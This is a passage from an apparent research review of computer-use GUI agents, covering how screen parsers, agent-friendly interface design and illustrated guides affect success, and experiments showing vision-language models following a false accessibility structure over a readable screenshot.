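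A screen parser's list is much less accurate than the platform's. *GUI-360°* also tested OmniParser V2, the parser behind the key elements in the first experiment. It found 46% of the usable controls overall and 22% in Excel. Only 41% of the boxes it drew overlapped a control enough to count as a match. Some of the unmatched boxes probably correctly mark text that a user can't click, but an agent still has to read past them.

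*Focused Omni-Modal GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, October 2026) measured how OmniParser affects the performance of four open models on phone tasks. The paper's "exact match" score measures step success and counts a click as correct only if it lands inside the target's box. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Action type, without → with parser | Exact match, without → with parser |
|---|---|---|
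| Qwen2.5-Omni | 49.6 → 48.4 | 12.6 → 7.7 |
| VITA-1.5 | 14.0 → 17.1 | 9.6 → 7.5 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36.0 → 37.2 | 13.6 → 12.4 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 24.4 → 32.1 | 8.9 → 6.1 |

The parser made three of the four models better at choosing the type of action, but it made all four worse at completing the step. Zhang, He and colleagues argue that a parsed screen makes the type of action more obvious but loses the surrounding detail models need for exact coordinates and text. They didn't test that explanation separately, and badly placed boxes would produce a similar pattern.

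The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of steps out of 508, so the test set probably had 508 steps. If so, Qwen2.5-Omni lost 25 correct steps and MiniCPM-o lost only 6, which could easily be chance. The models were also weak already, and some of the tasks depended on sound or video, which a parser can't help with. The result shows that adding labels to a screen can't be assumed to help, but it doesn't show how a parser would affect a strong agent.

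### Changing the interface

Developers can instead make the elements easier to read. In *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built several versions of a small word processor, all with the same 63 functions. The baseline versions followed Jakob Nielsen's ten usability heuristics, a standard set of rules for designing software for people. The revised versions added changes meant for agents. The researchers tested three agents. Two were single models, and the third, Agent-S3, used GPT-5.4-mini to plan and UI-TARS-7B to locate elements. The table shows the share of tasks completed within 30 steps.

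| Change to the interface | Qwen3-VL-8B | OpenCUA-7B | Agent-S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and labels always visible | 0.13 → 0.31 | 0.12 → 0.32 | 0.26 → 0.49 |
| Stable layout, consistent controls | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.13 → 0.23 | 0.18 → 0.45 |
| Explicit controls for each step | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.15 → 0.35 | 0.20 → 0.40 |
| Documentation and ready-made skills | 0.03 → 0.38 | 0.08 → 0.23 | 0.18 → 0.41 |
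| All four | 0.13 → 0.59 | 0.12 → 0.54 | 0.21 → 0.61 |

The first change is the closest to better element information. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe it as making states visible, but their examples are larger buttons and permanent text labels instead of names that appear only on hover. A person can hover over an icon to learn what it does, but an agent that works from separate screenshots will usually never see the name. These examples help an agent find a button and learn its function, but do less to show the button's current state.

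The agents' failures fit this reading. A language model sorted Agent-S3's failed runs by cause. After the first change, grounding errors fell from 42% to 12% of all runs, and reasoning errors rose from 25% to 37%. Human reviewers found the same shift, with grounding errors falling from 33% to 11% and reasoning errors rising from 26% to 33%. Presumably, in more runs the agent used the right buttons but then failed because of its plan.

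The rise from 0.18 to 0.45 with a stable layout is less certain, because the reported spread is ±0.10 before the change and ±0.21 after it. One example also replaces dragging a picture to rotate it with a dedicated rotate control, which makes the task easier to carry out as well as easier to understand. The researchers designed the tasks around the parts of the interface they had changed, so the results measure how much a fix helps where the problem exists, and the problem may affect only a small part of ordinary software.

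*A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026) looked at both cases. Gao's system, Affora, is a set of web components and design rules that keep a page's controls, choices and state in the DOM, where an agent can read them. Gao first compared 60 kinds of component, such as menus, sliders and date pickers, built in plain HTML and in eight popular component libraries. Agents completed 91% of the tasks in plain HTML and between 68% and 87% in the libraries. Many failures involved menu options that enter the DOM only when someone opens the menu, or results that appear only briefly in a pop-up message.

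In a repair test, correcting the function that the DOM declared for each control raised the agents' success rate from 43% to 67%. Adding the available choices and the current state raised it to 90%, a gain about as large as the one from correcting the function.

Appearance mattered much less. Gao kept the DOM fixed and changed the look of five components across sixteen visual themes. Agents that read the DOM completed 99.5% of tasks, the same as with the browser's own controls. Agents that read pixels completed 92%, compared with 94% with the browser's controls. In another test, every possible target was marked for the agents that read pixels, and their success rate stayed between 98.7% and 99.8% whether the styling followed convention or contradicted it. With scores this close to the maximum, these tasks may have been too easy to expose a difference, and the marks made the elements much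 easier to find.

On websites and apps that other people had built, Affora helped only where information was missing:

| Application and type of target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| shadcn-admin, behind a label that doesn't suggest it | 23% | 64% |
| shadcn-admin, behind a label that does | 79% | 74% |
| shadcn-admin, already visible | 93% | 90% |
| Atomic CRM, all targets | 72% | 71% |
| WebShop, original rules | 8% | 8% |
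| WebShop, with a new rule for hidden radio buttons | 8% | 68% |

WebShop's product options were radio buttons hidden from the agent, and the original rules didn't cover them. Gao added a rule for them after seeing the failure, so the rise to 68% shows how much the missing information helped, but not that Affora would catch the next such problem.

The best evidence that the information itself made the difference comes from an online shop built with Magento. Successful attempts fell from 33 of 216 to 16 when Gao removed information from some components, and rose to 34 when Gao repaired those components. The agents failed most of these tasks in every condition, so the missing information was only one of their problems.

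In another set of tests, agents completed 46 of 60 attempts on the original pages, 45 of 60 after Gao added accessibility labels and structured data, and all 60 with Affora. Missing labels are common on phones, but adding labels doesn't always give agents the information they need. For example, a label on a closed menu doesn't reveal the options inside it.

The agents also completed all 60 attempts when the pages were unchanged and a separate text file contained the information they needed. Gao tested only small and mid-tier models, and it isn't clear that a strong agent would gain as much from either aid.

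### Written procedures and reference screenshots

For a stronger agent, adding written steps made almost no difference to success. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 176 desktop tasks, using one wording that described only the desired result and another that also gave the steps. One task is to create three tracks called Drums, Bass and Synth in the audio editor Audacity. The longer wording adds the menu path for creating each track (Tracks, Add New, Mono Track), the location of the rename option, and the shortcut for saving (Ctrl+S).

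The share of tasks completed rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, or from 105 tasks to 106. The average share of checks passed rose from 74.0% to 75.8%. The clearest change was in time per task, which fell by 21%, from 397 to 315 seconds.

These procedures contain part of the answer, since they list the right menus in the right order, which makes the tiny gain more surprising. But they don't include coordinates, and the agent can't use them to tell whether a step has worked. GPT-5.4 could probably find most of the routes by exploring, so the procedures mainly saved it time.

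Zhou, Zhang and colleagues had also examined 80 of GPT-5.4's failures on their full set of 440 tasks. They attributed 61.3% to workflow errors, such as steps in the wrong order or a missed confirmation, and the rest to trouble finding menus and controls. The two categories often overlap, so the split is approximate. If the agent had failed at workflows because it didn't know the steps, the written procedures should have helped more. It probably lost track of its progress or carried out a known step badly.

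Pictures can supply some of what a written procedure leaves out. In *VISUALSKILL*, Jiang, An and colleagues (2026) produced a guide for each of several applications, including LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. They drew on the official manual and on software agents that explored the running application, partly by examining failures on separate training tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 chose which topics to open from an index, so nobody selected the information to fit the right action for a test task.

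Each guide came in two versions, one with text and screenshots and one with only text, which described the same visual details. Over 177 tasks, the agent's average score was 0.303 without a guide, 0.373 with the text-only version and 0.456 with the version that included screenshots.

Those averages give equal weight to eight groups of tasks, but one group, GIMP, has only six tasks. The screenshots raised its score from 0.167 to 0.333, which is one extra success. If every task counts equally, the three scores become 0.324, 0.409 and 0.481, and the screenshots add 7.2 points instead of 8.3. Most of the gain is therefore not due to the small groups.

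Part of the benefit was that the agent could find the right element more easily. Many icons are hard to describe, and even a phrase such as "Save at the bottom of the dialog" can be hard to follow. In the text version, the agent given that phrase clicked the dialog's title bar and closed the application. A screenshot would have shown the button and its position.

The screenshots also helped the agent check the current state, because after each action it could compare its screen with a picture of the expected result. This helped most when an action failed silently. In LibreOffice Writer, for example, a margin field can appear to accept a number with a unit and then reject it. The screenshots added little on tasks with short, explicit sequences of actions, where words were enough.

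Pictures helped more when they came from the running applications as well as the manuals. The versions with pictures scored 1.9 points higher than the text versions when the guides were based only on the manuals, and 8.3 points higher after the researchers added material from the applications, including dialogs that appear only partway through a task.

The agent also had to look at the pictures. In the Writer training tasks, it viewed an average of 0.8 pictures per task when it had to open each one separately, compared with 7.9 when they came with the text. Test scores in the three applications compared were 3 to 4 points lower when it had to open the pictures separately.

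A weaker model, Qwen3.5-397B, lost the whole benefit with the illustrated guide, scoring about as well as with no guide. It also began to make malformed tool calls, which Jiang, An and colleagues link to the length of the input. The Qwen models that did worse with hundreds of Excel controls may have had a similar problem. Correct information makes the input longer, which can hurt a weaker model more than the information helps it.

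## Experiment 3: a structure that contradicts the screenshot

In the first experiment, false descriptions lowered the agents' step success by at most 4 points, but the paper doesn't report whether the false text concerned the element an agent needed. In a test published in July 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave a model a screenshot and a structure of the same screen that disagreed about one element. They then asked the model about that element, so the false information always concerned the element it needed.

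In the rail app, the screenshot might show a fare of £17.90 while the structure still lists £12.40. A model that answers £12.40 may have misread the screenshot, or it may have read it correctly but used the fare from the structure. Zhang and colleagues distinguished these cases by also asking the question with the screenshot alone. The models only had to answer questions in this experiment, but the study later tests clicks and longer tasks.

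Only agents that receive both the screenshot and the structure can encounter this conflict. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 open-source GUI agents and found that 27% combine the two. Another 58% use only screenshots. The remaining 15% use only the structure, so they would accept the £12.40 because they have no screenshot to check it against.

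### The probes and the right answers

Each test item, or probe, is a question about one element with two possible answers. The benchmark has 735 of them:

| Screens | Probes | Question | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from the dataset Multimodal-Mind2Web | 120 | What text does the element show? | Other text from the same page |
| Android apps from Rico | 50 | What type of element is it? | A text label, when it is an icon, image or switch |
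| Desktop software from ScreenSpot-Pro | 60 | Is it an icon or a text label? | The opposite type |
| Live websites | 225 | What text does the element show? | The differing text already in the page's structure |
| Android elements that may be missing from the screen | 250 | Is the element visible? | Yes |
| Android elements that are on the screen | 30 | Is the element visible? | None, as these are a control |

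For the first 230 probes, the researchers edited the structure to create the conflict. In one web probe, the screenshot shows an element that reads "Reservations". The researchers kept the screenshot as it was and changed the element's text in the structure to "Budget Truck". The right answer is still "Reservations", because the screenshot determines the right answer throughout the benchmark.

Two annotators checked the proposed answers while looking only at the screenshots. They agreed with 94% of the answers for web text and 96% for Android widgets, but only 82% and 88% for desktop software. These annotators were AI models for the groups of probes that Zhang and colleagues added when expanding the benchmark. People checked the missing Android elements.

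Trusting the screenshot over the structure makes sense when the screenshot is at least as recent, but sometimes it is older. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found in *OSWorld-Human* that generating an accessibility tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, depending on the application. If an agent takes its screenshot before that wait, the tree may contain a newer fare than the screenshot, which would then be the wrong source to trust. On the live websites, Zhang and colleagues always took the screenshot last.

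### Changing one source at a time

Each probe can run under several conditions:

- the picture alone, which shows whether the model can read the element
- the picture with a correct structure
- the picture with a false structure
- an altered picture with a correct structure
- the structure alone
- neither source, with the element covered up, which shows what the model would guess

Comparing conditions on the same probe isolates the effect of each change. This matters in the Reservations example because "Budget Truck" also appears on that page, so a model might pick it after looking at the wrong part of the screenshot. But it would then probably make the same mistake when given the screenshot alone.

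The researchers used two main measures. The structure-following rate (SFR) is the share of probes on which the model gives the structure's false value:

SFR = (1/N) Σ 1[y_i = b_i]

N is the number of probes, y_i is the model's answer to probe i when the sources conflict, and b_i is the false value. The term 1[ ] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

This rate includes cases where the model couldn't read the picture anyway. The Perception-Fusion Gap (PFG) leaves those out:

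PFG = (1/|C|) Σ_{i in C} 1[y_i = b_i]

C is the set of probes the model answered correctly from the picture alone, and |C| is its size. A gap of 0 means the false structure never changed a correct reading, and a gap of 1 means it always did.

InternVL3-8B, an open model from the Shanghai group OpenGVLab, read 89.2% of the web-text probes (about 107 of 120) correctly from the screenshot. When the false structure was added, it gave the false value on 74.7% of those (about 80), a gap of about 0.75.

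GPT-5.4's results show how the two measures differ. It gave the false value on 66 of the 120 probes, for a structure-following rate of 0.55. With the picture alone, it had read 111 probes correctly, and it gave the false value on 57 of those 111, for a gap of 0.51. The other nine false answers were on the nine probes it had got wrong with the picture alone.

### Results on web text

All seven models often abandoned a correct reading. The 95% intervals in the table come from a separate calculation that accounts for probes that share a website or task. Its central estimates differ from the listed gaps by up to 0.03. The last column gives a stricter version of the gap, which the researchers calculated only for the four open models.

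| Model | Structure-following rate | Perception-Fusion Gap | 95% interval for the gap | Stricter gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.17–0.45 | 0.34 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.38–0.57 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.42–0.61 | |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.47–0.69 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.60–0.77 | |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.60–0.84 | 0.77 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.68–0.82 | 0.75 |

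The probes weren't hard. When the screenshot and structure agreed, GPT-5.4 answered 99% of the web-text probes correctly, and GPT-4o 100%.

The models also used the screenshot. GPT-5.4 gave the false value 94% of the time when it had only the structure, and 55% of the time when it also had the screenshot.

Newer or larger models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-4o, but Qwen3-VL-30B did much worse than the older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All three closed models come from OpenAI, and the researchers accessed them through names that can refer to different models over time. The researchers therefore base their main claims on the four open models, which have between 7 and 30 billion parameters. None of the seven models is among the best of late 2026.

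With only two options, a model can guess correctly from the picture, and the gap then counts that lucky guess as if the model had read the picture. GPT-5.4's results suggest that this is a small problem. If its nine errors on the picture were random guesses, about nine of its 111 correct answers were lucky guesses. Even if all nine of those became wrong under conflict, so did 48 of the other 102 (47%).

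The stricter gap checks more directly whether the false answers come from trouble finding a small piece of text on a busy page. The researchers cropped the screenshot tightly around the target and asked each question again. The four open models answered between 91% and 93% of these cropped probes correctly. The stricter gap includes only the probes that a model read correctly from the crop. It differed from the original gap by no more than 0.06, and the largest change was an increase, so the false answers don't come mainly from trouble finding the text.

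The models might also have found the false values more plausible than the true ones. To test this, the researchers drew the false value onto the screenshot and left the structure correct. GPT-5.4 gave the screenshot's false value 35% of the time, so it usually gave the structure's value instead. InternVL3-8B gave the false value 13% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 63%. When the researchers redrew the true value in the same place, at least 99% of answers were correct, so the drawing itself didn't confuse the models. Largely the same models gave the structure's value most often in both arrangements, which suggests that the source of the value mattered rather than its particular words.

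### Conflicts from live websites

A developer would rarely replace "Reservations" with "Budget Truck" by accident, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on the 225 unedited mismatches from live websites. The results include only the 182 mismatches for which the annotators could confirm the displayed value.

Some conflicts involved descriptive text in an element's `aria-label` (a name for screen readers) or `title` (which usually appears as a tooltip). In the rail app, the Buy button might have the label "Complete your purchase", which differs from the word on the button but isn't wrong.

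Others were stale snapshots. The researchers' software saved the page's structure, waited for a fixed time and then took the screenshot. It kept elements whose text had changed in between, such as tickers, clocks and counters. The table shows how often each model gave the structure's value:

| Model | Differing `aria-label` | Differing `title` | Stale snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
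| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

Descriptive text almost never misled the models, but old values often did. A likely reason is that a description doesn't look like an answer to the question. "Complete your purchase" is an odd answer when someone asks what a button displays, while £12.40 is a plausible answer to a question about the fare. Each of the four models could read between 94% and 96% of the live-website elements from the picture alone.

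The stale-snapshot results come from only 42 probes on 11 websites. InternVL3-8B gave false answers on 37 of the 42 probes (0.88), and the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.75. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave false answers on 16 (0.38), with a lower end of 0.25. These intervals treat every probe as independent, but probes from one website may share quirks, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that their edited conflicts are no harsher than natural ones. They found that the true and false text differed at least as much in the edited pairs as in the natural pairs on every measure, and a larger difference should make a conflict easier to notice. But 160 of the 225 natural pairs involved descriptive text, which hardly misled the models. An old share price may differ from the new one by a single digit, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether the edited probes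 resemble stale values.

The test also doesn't show how often stale snapshots occur in ordinary use. The researchers' software created the mismatch by waiting, without anyone editing the pages. The paper says that deployment produces stale values "on every dynamic page", but gives no measurements. Many of the changes would also be harmless, like the ticking clock in the rail app.

The problem probably occurs outside tests too. Abhyankar and colleagues measured delays of 3 to 26 seconds, which is plenty of time for a fare to change. Shao and colleagues found that 8 of their 40 agents could report that an action had worked before the screen had updated. In one of these, cua, the capture after a key press could still show the screen from before it. The picture and structure wouldn't necessarily disagree, though, since both could be old.

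Missing, wrong, stale or incomplete screen information accounted for 26.3% of the 335 failures that Shao and colleagues confirmed. They found many of those failures by searching all 40 agents for repeats of a known defect, so the percentage doesn't measure how often agents fail in everyday use. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that allows for faulty screen information by checking each target against the live screen before it acts.

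### Elements that aren't on the screen

The structure can also list an element that the screen doesn't show. The rail app might close a dialog but leave its Cancel button in the accessibility tree. An agent that relies on the tree may then try to press the button.

Zhang and colleagues took such elements from the CLAY screens and counted only the 114 that both human checkers had confirmed were absent from the screenshot. Li and colleagues had already deleted anything the structure marked as invisible, so none of these elements were marked that way.

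The researchers first asked whether each element was visible in the picture alone, then asked again with a structure that listed it:

| Model | Correctly called absent from the picture | Called visible with the structure added | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45% | 99% | 50 of 51 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 94% | 82 of 88 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 60% | 75% | 43 of 68 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 75% | 19% | 2 of 85 |

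The structure clearly affected the first two models' answers, but the last column is harder to interpret than the results for web text. These models were much worse at recognising an absence than at reading a word, so more of their correct answers may be guesses. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did no better than chance on the picture, so it's hard to say that the structure overrode something it had seen.

The same problem affects OS-Atlas-7B, which got 46 of the 114 wrong from the picture. If those errors were coin-toss guesses, about 46 of its 68 correct answers were lucky guesses too, enough to account for all 43 that changed. For InternVL3-8B, the same calculation gives 26 lucky guesses. Even if all 26 changed, 56 of its other 62 correct answers also changed, so guessing doesn't explain its result.

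A false text report can also make a model answer that a visible object is absent. *ToolGate* (2026) found that, with ordinary photographs, one model's probability of identifying a visible object as visible fell to 0.142 when the model received the report "no target object detected."

Missing elements barely affected Qwen3-VL-30B, although it had one of the largest gaps on web text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that greater capability can fix one problem without fixing the other. The comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B supports that but doesn't show that size was the cause, because the models also differ in generation and training.

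### Icons and types of element

On the probes about an element's type, most general models trusted the picture. The structure might list a text label where the screen showed a switch, and the model had to choose between the two. These are the structure-following rates:

| Model | Android widgets | Desktop software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
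| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.60 | 0.98 |

GPT-4o gave the false value for 72% of the web-text probes but for only one of the 50 Android widgets. So these models are more likely to copy text from the structure than to repeat a claim that conflicts with an element's appearance.

The desktop figures overstate the problem for the strongest models. Many toolbar buttons show an icon with a word beside it, and the two annotators often disagreed about which type to call them. Both annotators confirmed the proposed answer for only 46 of the 60 probes. On those 46, GPT-5.4's rate of "false" answers fell from 0.32 to 0.13, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.23 to 0.04. The other 14 probes accounted for 13 of GPT-5.4's 19 "false" answers and 12 of GPT-4o's 14.

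The doubtful probes don't explain the results for GPT-5.4-nano and OS-Atlas-7B, whose rates on the confirmed probes were 0.94 and 0.98. GPT-5.4-nano recognised the icons from the picture 94% of the time, so its results weren't simply due to a failure to recognise them.

OS-Atlas-7B had extra training in using graphical interfaces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning to act from an interface's structure made the model rely on that structure. That could be true, but they didn't run the same test on Qwen2-VL-7B, the model OS-Atlas-7B started from. OS-Atlas-7B also followed the structure less often on web text than five of the other six models did, so any such effect wasn't the same everywhere.

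### Removing only the false value

A model could give the false value because it copied it from the structure, or because a long structure drew its attention away from the screenshot. Zhang and colleagues tested this by altering Qwen2.5-VL-7B's input. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. The researchers set these numbers to zero for the tokens that spelled the false value in the structure. In the Reservations example, this would blank out "Budget Truck" and leave the rest of the structure in place.

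They then compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answers. The model had favoured the false value on 53 web-text probes, and the researchers could locate that value's tokens in 41 of them. When they blanked out those tokens, the model switched to the picture's value in 26 of the 41 probes (63%). It switched in only 3% of cases when they blanked out the same number of random tokens, and in 2% when they blanked out a different piece of text of the same length.

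The false value itself therefore caused many of the wrong answers, since neither the length of the structure nor general damage to the input can explain the difference between 0.63 and 0.03. A simpler test on GPT-5.4 gave a similar result. Deleting the target's value from the structure but keeping the surrounding text cut the model's structure-following rate from 0.55 to 0.14. Shortening the structure or changing its format moved the rate by no more than 0.03.

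Without the false value in the structure, the picture is the only source for the answer, so a model that can read the picture should usually get it right. The test identifies the text that misled the model, but doesn't explain why the model gave that text more weight than the picture.

The copied value is also only part of the cause. In 15 of the 41 cases, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its false answer after the text was removed. InternVL3-8B had the largest gap of all seven models but switched in only 0.30 of cases, compared with 0.08 for random tokens. OS-Atlas-7B switched in 0.56 of cases. With GPT-5.4, putting the picture before the structure in the prompt reduced the structure-following rate from 0.55 to 0.24, even though the false value was still there.

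On desktop software, blanking out the false value changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer in only 2 of 37 cases, about as often as blanking out random tokens did, so those false answers didn't come from copying a single word. The share of answers that switched is 0.33 across web, desktop and Android probes combined, and the 0.63 applies only to web text.

Setting numbers to zero is also a crude way to remove information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not necessarily a neutral value for a model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes earlier findings that the results of such tests depend on what replaces the missing part. The random-token comparison partly addresses this concern, since those tokens were also set to zero. Replacing "Budget Truck" with another ordinary phrase would have been a useful further check.

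Zhang and colleagues go further and say that the models processed the visual evidence and then overrode it. They support this with a measure of how strongly each part of the input influenced the answer. The picture had some influence on the answer in every web-text probe where the model followed the structure. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this influence averaged 0.028, compared with 0.034 when the model followed the picture. This is weak evidence, because a picture can slightly affect an answer even if the model hasn't read the relevant word. The results with the picture alone are more convincing because they show that the models could read the text, though not that they did so when the structure was also there.

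### When the picture is unreadable

Trusting the structure can help when the target is unreadable in the screenshot. Zhang and colleagues blurred the target in 180 probes until it was unreadable. With only the blurred picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose correctly 54% of the time and InternVL3-8B 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a correct structure raised those scores to 95% and 100%.

In the rail app, a fare in tiny grey type might be unreadable in a compressed screenshot but clear in the accessibility tree. An agent that ignored the tree would then miss the fare.

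Both models relied on the structure less when the picture was clear, as they should, but they still relied on it too much. When the structure was false, Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated its value on 84% of the blurred probes and 45% of the clear ones. For InternVL3-8B, the rates were 92% and 72%, a drop of only about a fifth.

### How people answered

Two people took the same kind of test on 120 probes, with 40 each from web text, Android widgets and desktop software. They saw the screenshot and the conflicting structure and had to pick the value on the screen. Each answered about 95% of the probes correctly and gave the structure's false value on 3%. Most of the remaining answers were "cannot tell", usually because a small piece of web text was too blurry to read.

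The task is therefore clear enough for a person, and ambiguous questions can't explain gaps as large as 0.75. The comparison isn't completely even, though, because the people could decline to answer and were explicitly asked to report what was on the screen. The models had to choose one of the two values and weren't told which source to trust when the two disagreed. Some of the difference may come from those instructions, since GPT-5.4 gave far fewer false answers when its prompt named the screenshot as the authority.

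## Why supplied text can outweigh the picture

Zhang and colleagues showed that a false value in the structure can outweigh a screenshot the model can read, but did not show why. Vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and underlie every GUI agent that reads screenshots, may generally favour text. Alternatively, the text in these tests may be stronger evidence because it states an answer that the model would otherwise have to find in the picture. Researchers have tested both explanations with photographs, documents and charts, where they can control how clear the picture and the text are.

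### "Blind faith in text"

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten models 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. Each question came with a picture and, in separate runs, three kinds of text:

- matching text, which leads to the right answer
- corrupted text, which leads to a wrong answer
- irrelevant text from Wikipedia

One question is which green vegetable is on a pizza. The matching text mentions pepper slices, which the picture shows, and the corrupted text mentions broccoli florets. A sentence before the text warned the models that the text might contain errors.

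The researchers also asked each question with only the picture and with only the text, and kept the cases where those two answers differed. Their main measure is the text preference ratio:

TPR = p_txt / (p_txt + p_img)

Here p_txt is the share of cases where the model, given both sources, repeats its text-only answer, and p_img is the share where it repeats its picture-only answer. The table gives the ratio for corrupted text, in percent:

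| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86 | 88 | 84 | 59 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 74 | 87 | 81 | 41 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 68 | 83 | 68 | 23 |
| Claude Haiku | 83 | 48 | 77 | 6 |
| Phi3.5 | 74 | 41 | 80 | 50 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59 | 57 | 61 | 60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52 | 52 | 80 | 7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29 | 37 | 70 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 | 49 | 1 |
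| Claude Sonnet | 10 | 3 | 29 | 1 |

Deng and colleagues call this pattern "blind faith in text", a phrase that describes LLaVA-NeXT-7B much better than Claude Sonnet. Models followed the false text more than half the time in 23 of the 40 combinations, and most of the exceptions come from web pages and the stronger closed models.

The ratio can also understate how much corrupted text harms accuracy, because it leaves out answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio on photographs was only 29%, but its accuracy there fell from 85.5% with no added text to 50.8% with corrupted text. Some of the additional wrong answers probably matched neither the picture nor the text.

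The web-page task is the closest to a GUI agent's work. The models had to identify a site's brand from its HTML and a screenshot, and the corrupted HTML contained another brand's name, as a phishing site's might. Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. The ratios for most closed models may be low because a brand's logo is easier to recognise than a small fare on a busy page.

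Larger models followed false text less often. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the ratio on photographs fell from 86% with 7 billion parameters to 68% with 34 billion, though on documents it fell by only 5 points. When the researchers retrieved passages that resembled the question but had nothing to do with the picture, models based their answers on the text most often when the resemblance was closest. Phi3.5 followed all three kinds of text more often when the text came before the picture. GPT-5.4 showed the same tendency with web pages in Experiment 3.

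### Does unbalanced training explain it?

Deng and colleagues suggest that models favour text because they learn from far more text than pictures. They support this with a theorem about a model trained on N text-only examples and M examples that include pictures. It gives an upper limit on the model's expected error for each kind of data, and the limits include these terms:

text only: M / (N + M) · ε

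with pictures: N / (N + M) · ε

The quantity ε is the largest difference in average error between the two kinds of data that any allowed setting of the model could produce. With nine text-only examples for every one with a picture, the terms are 0.1ε and 0.9ε. The remaining terms account for the lowest error the model could achieve on each kind of data and the effect of a limited sample.

This is a weak explanation of the results. The theorem sets upper limits on the errors, but the actual errors could be far lower. The examples with pictures also contain text, so a high error on them doesn't show which source the model would follow in a conflict. Nobody varied N and M in the models' original training to see whether the preference changed. Most vision-language models start from a language model trained on huge amounts of text, so imbalance alone doesn't easily explain why Claude Sonnet and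 LLaVA-NeXT-7B behave so differently.

There is better evidence that training matters in some way. Deng and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 more examples, some with matching, corrupted or irrelevant text. Its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 71.3% on photographs with corrupted text and fell from 92.3% to 87.6% on those with matching text. The model could evidently interpret most of those pictures already, and a little training changed how it used the text.

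### Models that favour the picture

*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) found that some models tend to favor the picture over the text. The researchers paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four 7-billion-parameter models to report the content of either the picture or the caption. Deng and colleagues had asked only about the picture, so they couldn't tell whether a picture might also override a request to report the text.

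InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when they had to report the caption, mostly because they reported the picture instead. Qwen2.5-VL's behaviour depended on the images. When captions were false, it reported the picture correctly 91.7% of the time on the Pascal VOC dataset but only 34.5% on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide.

Other tests also found that the preference depends on both the model and the task. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) compared the share of answers based on the picture with the share based on the text. The difference ranged from 56.8 points in favour of the picture to 74.4 points in favour of the text. Models tended to favour the text on simple problems and the picture on harder ones, such as finding the roots of a more complicated polynomial. *Grounding on Request* (2026) reports that all three of its models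 favoured text on one set of conflicts, but its two Qwen models favoured the picture on two other sets.

Hua and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that a model's successive layers produce to represent its input. On Pascal VOC, the classifiers could recover both the picture's content and the caption's with high accuracy, so the models hadn't lost either source. In the last layers, the classifiers could also tell almost perfectly whether the picture and caption agreed.

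A classifier can recover information that the model never uses, so the classifier's success doesn't explain the model's answers by itself. A second analysis came closer to explaining them. The researchers grouped the last layer's numbers into clusters and checked whether the clusters matched the pictures or the captions better. The more the clusters favored the source the model was asked about, the more accurately the model tended to report that source, with a correlation of 0.94 across models, datasets and requests.

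The researchers also changed the models directly. An attention head is a component that moves information between parts of the input, and Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of individual heads in Qwen2.5-VL by 10. The table shows the percentage of correct reports on Pascal VOC:

| Change | Asked for the picture | Asked for the caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 86.0 |
| Stronger picture head | 96.3 | 55.0 |
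| Stronger caption head | 73.5 | 96.3 |
| Stronger "router" head | 95.2 | 92.3 |

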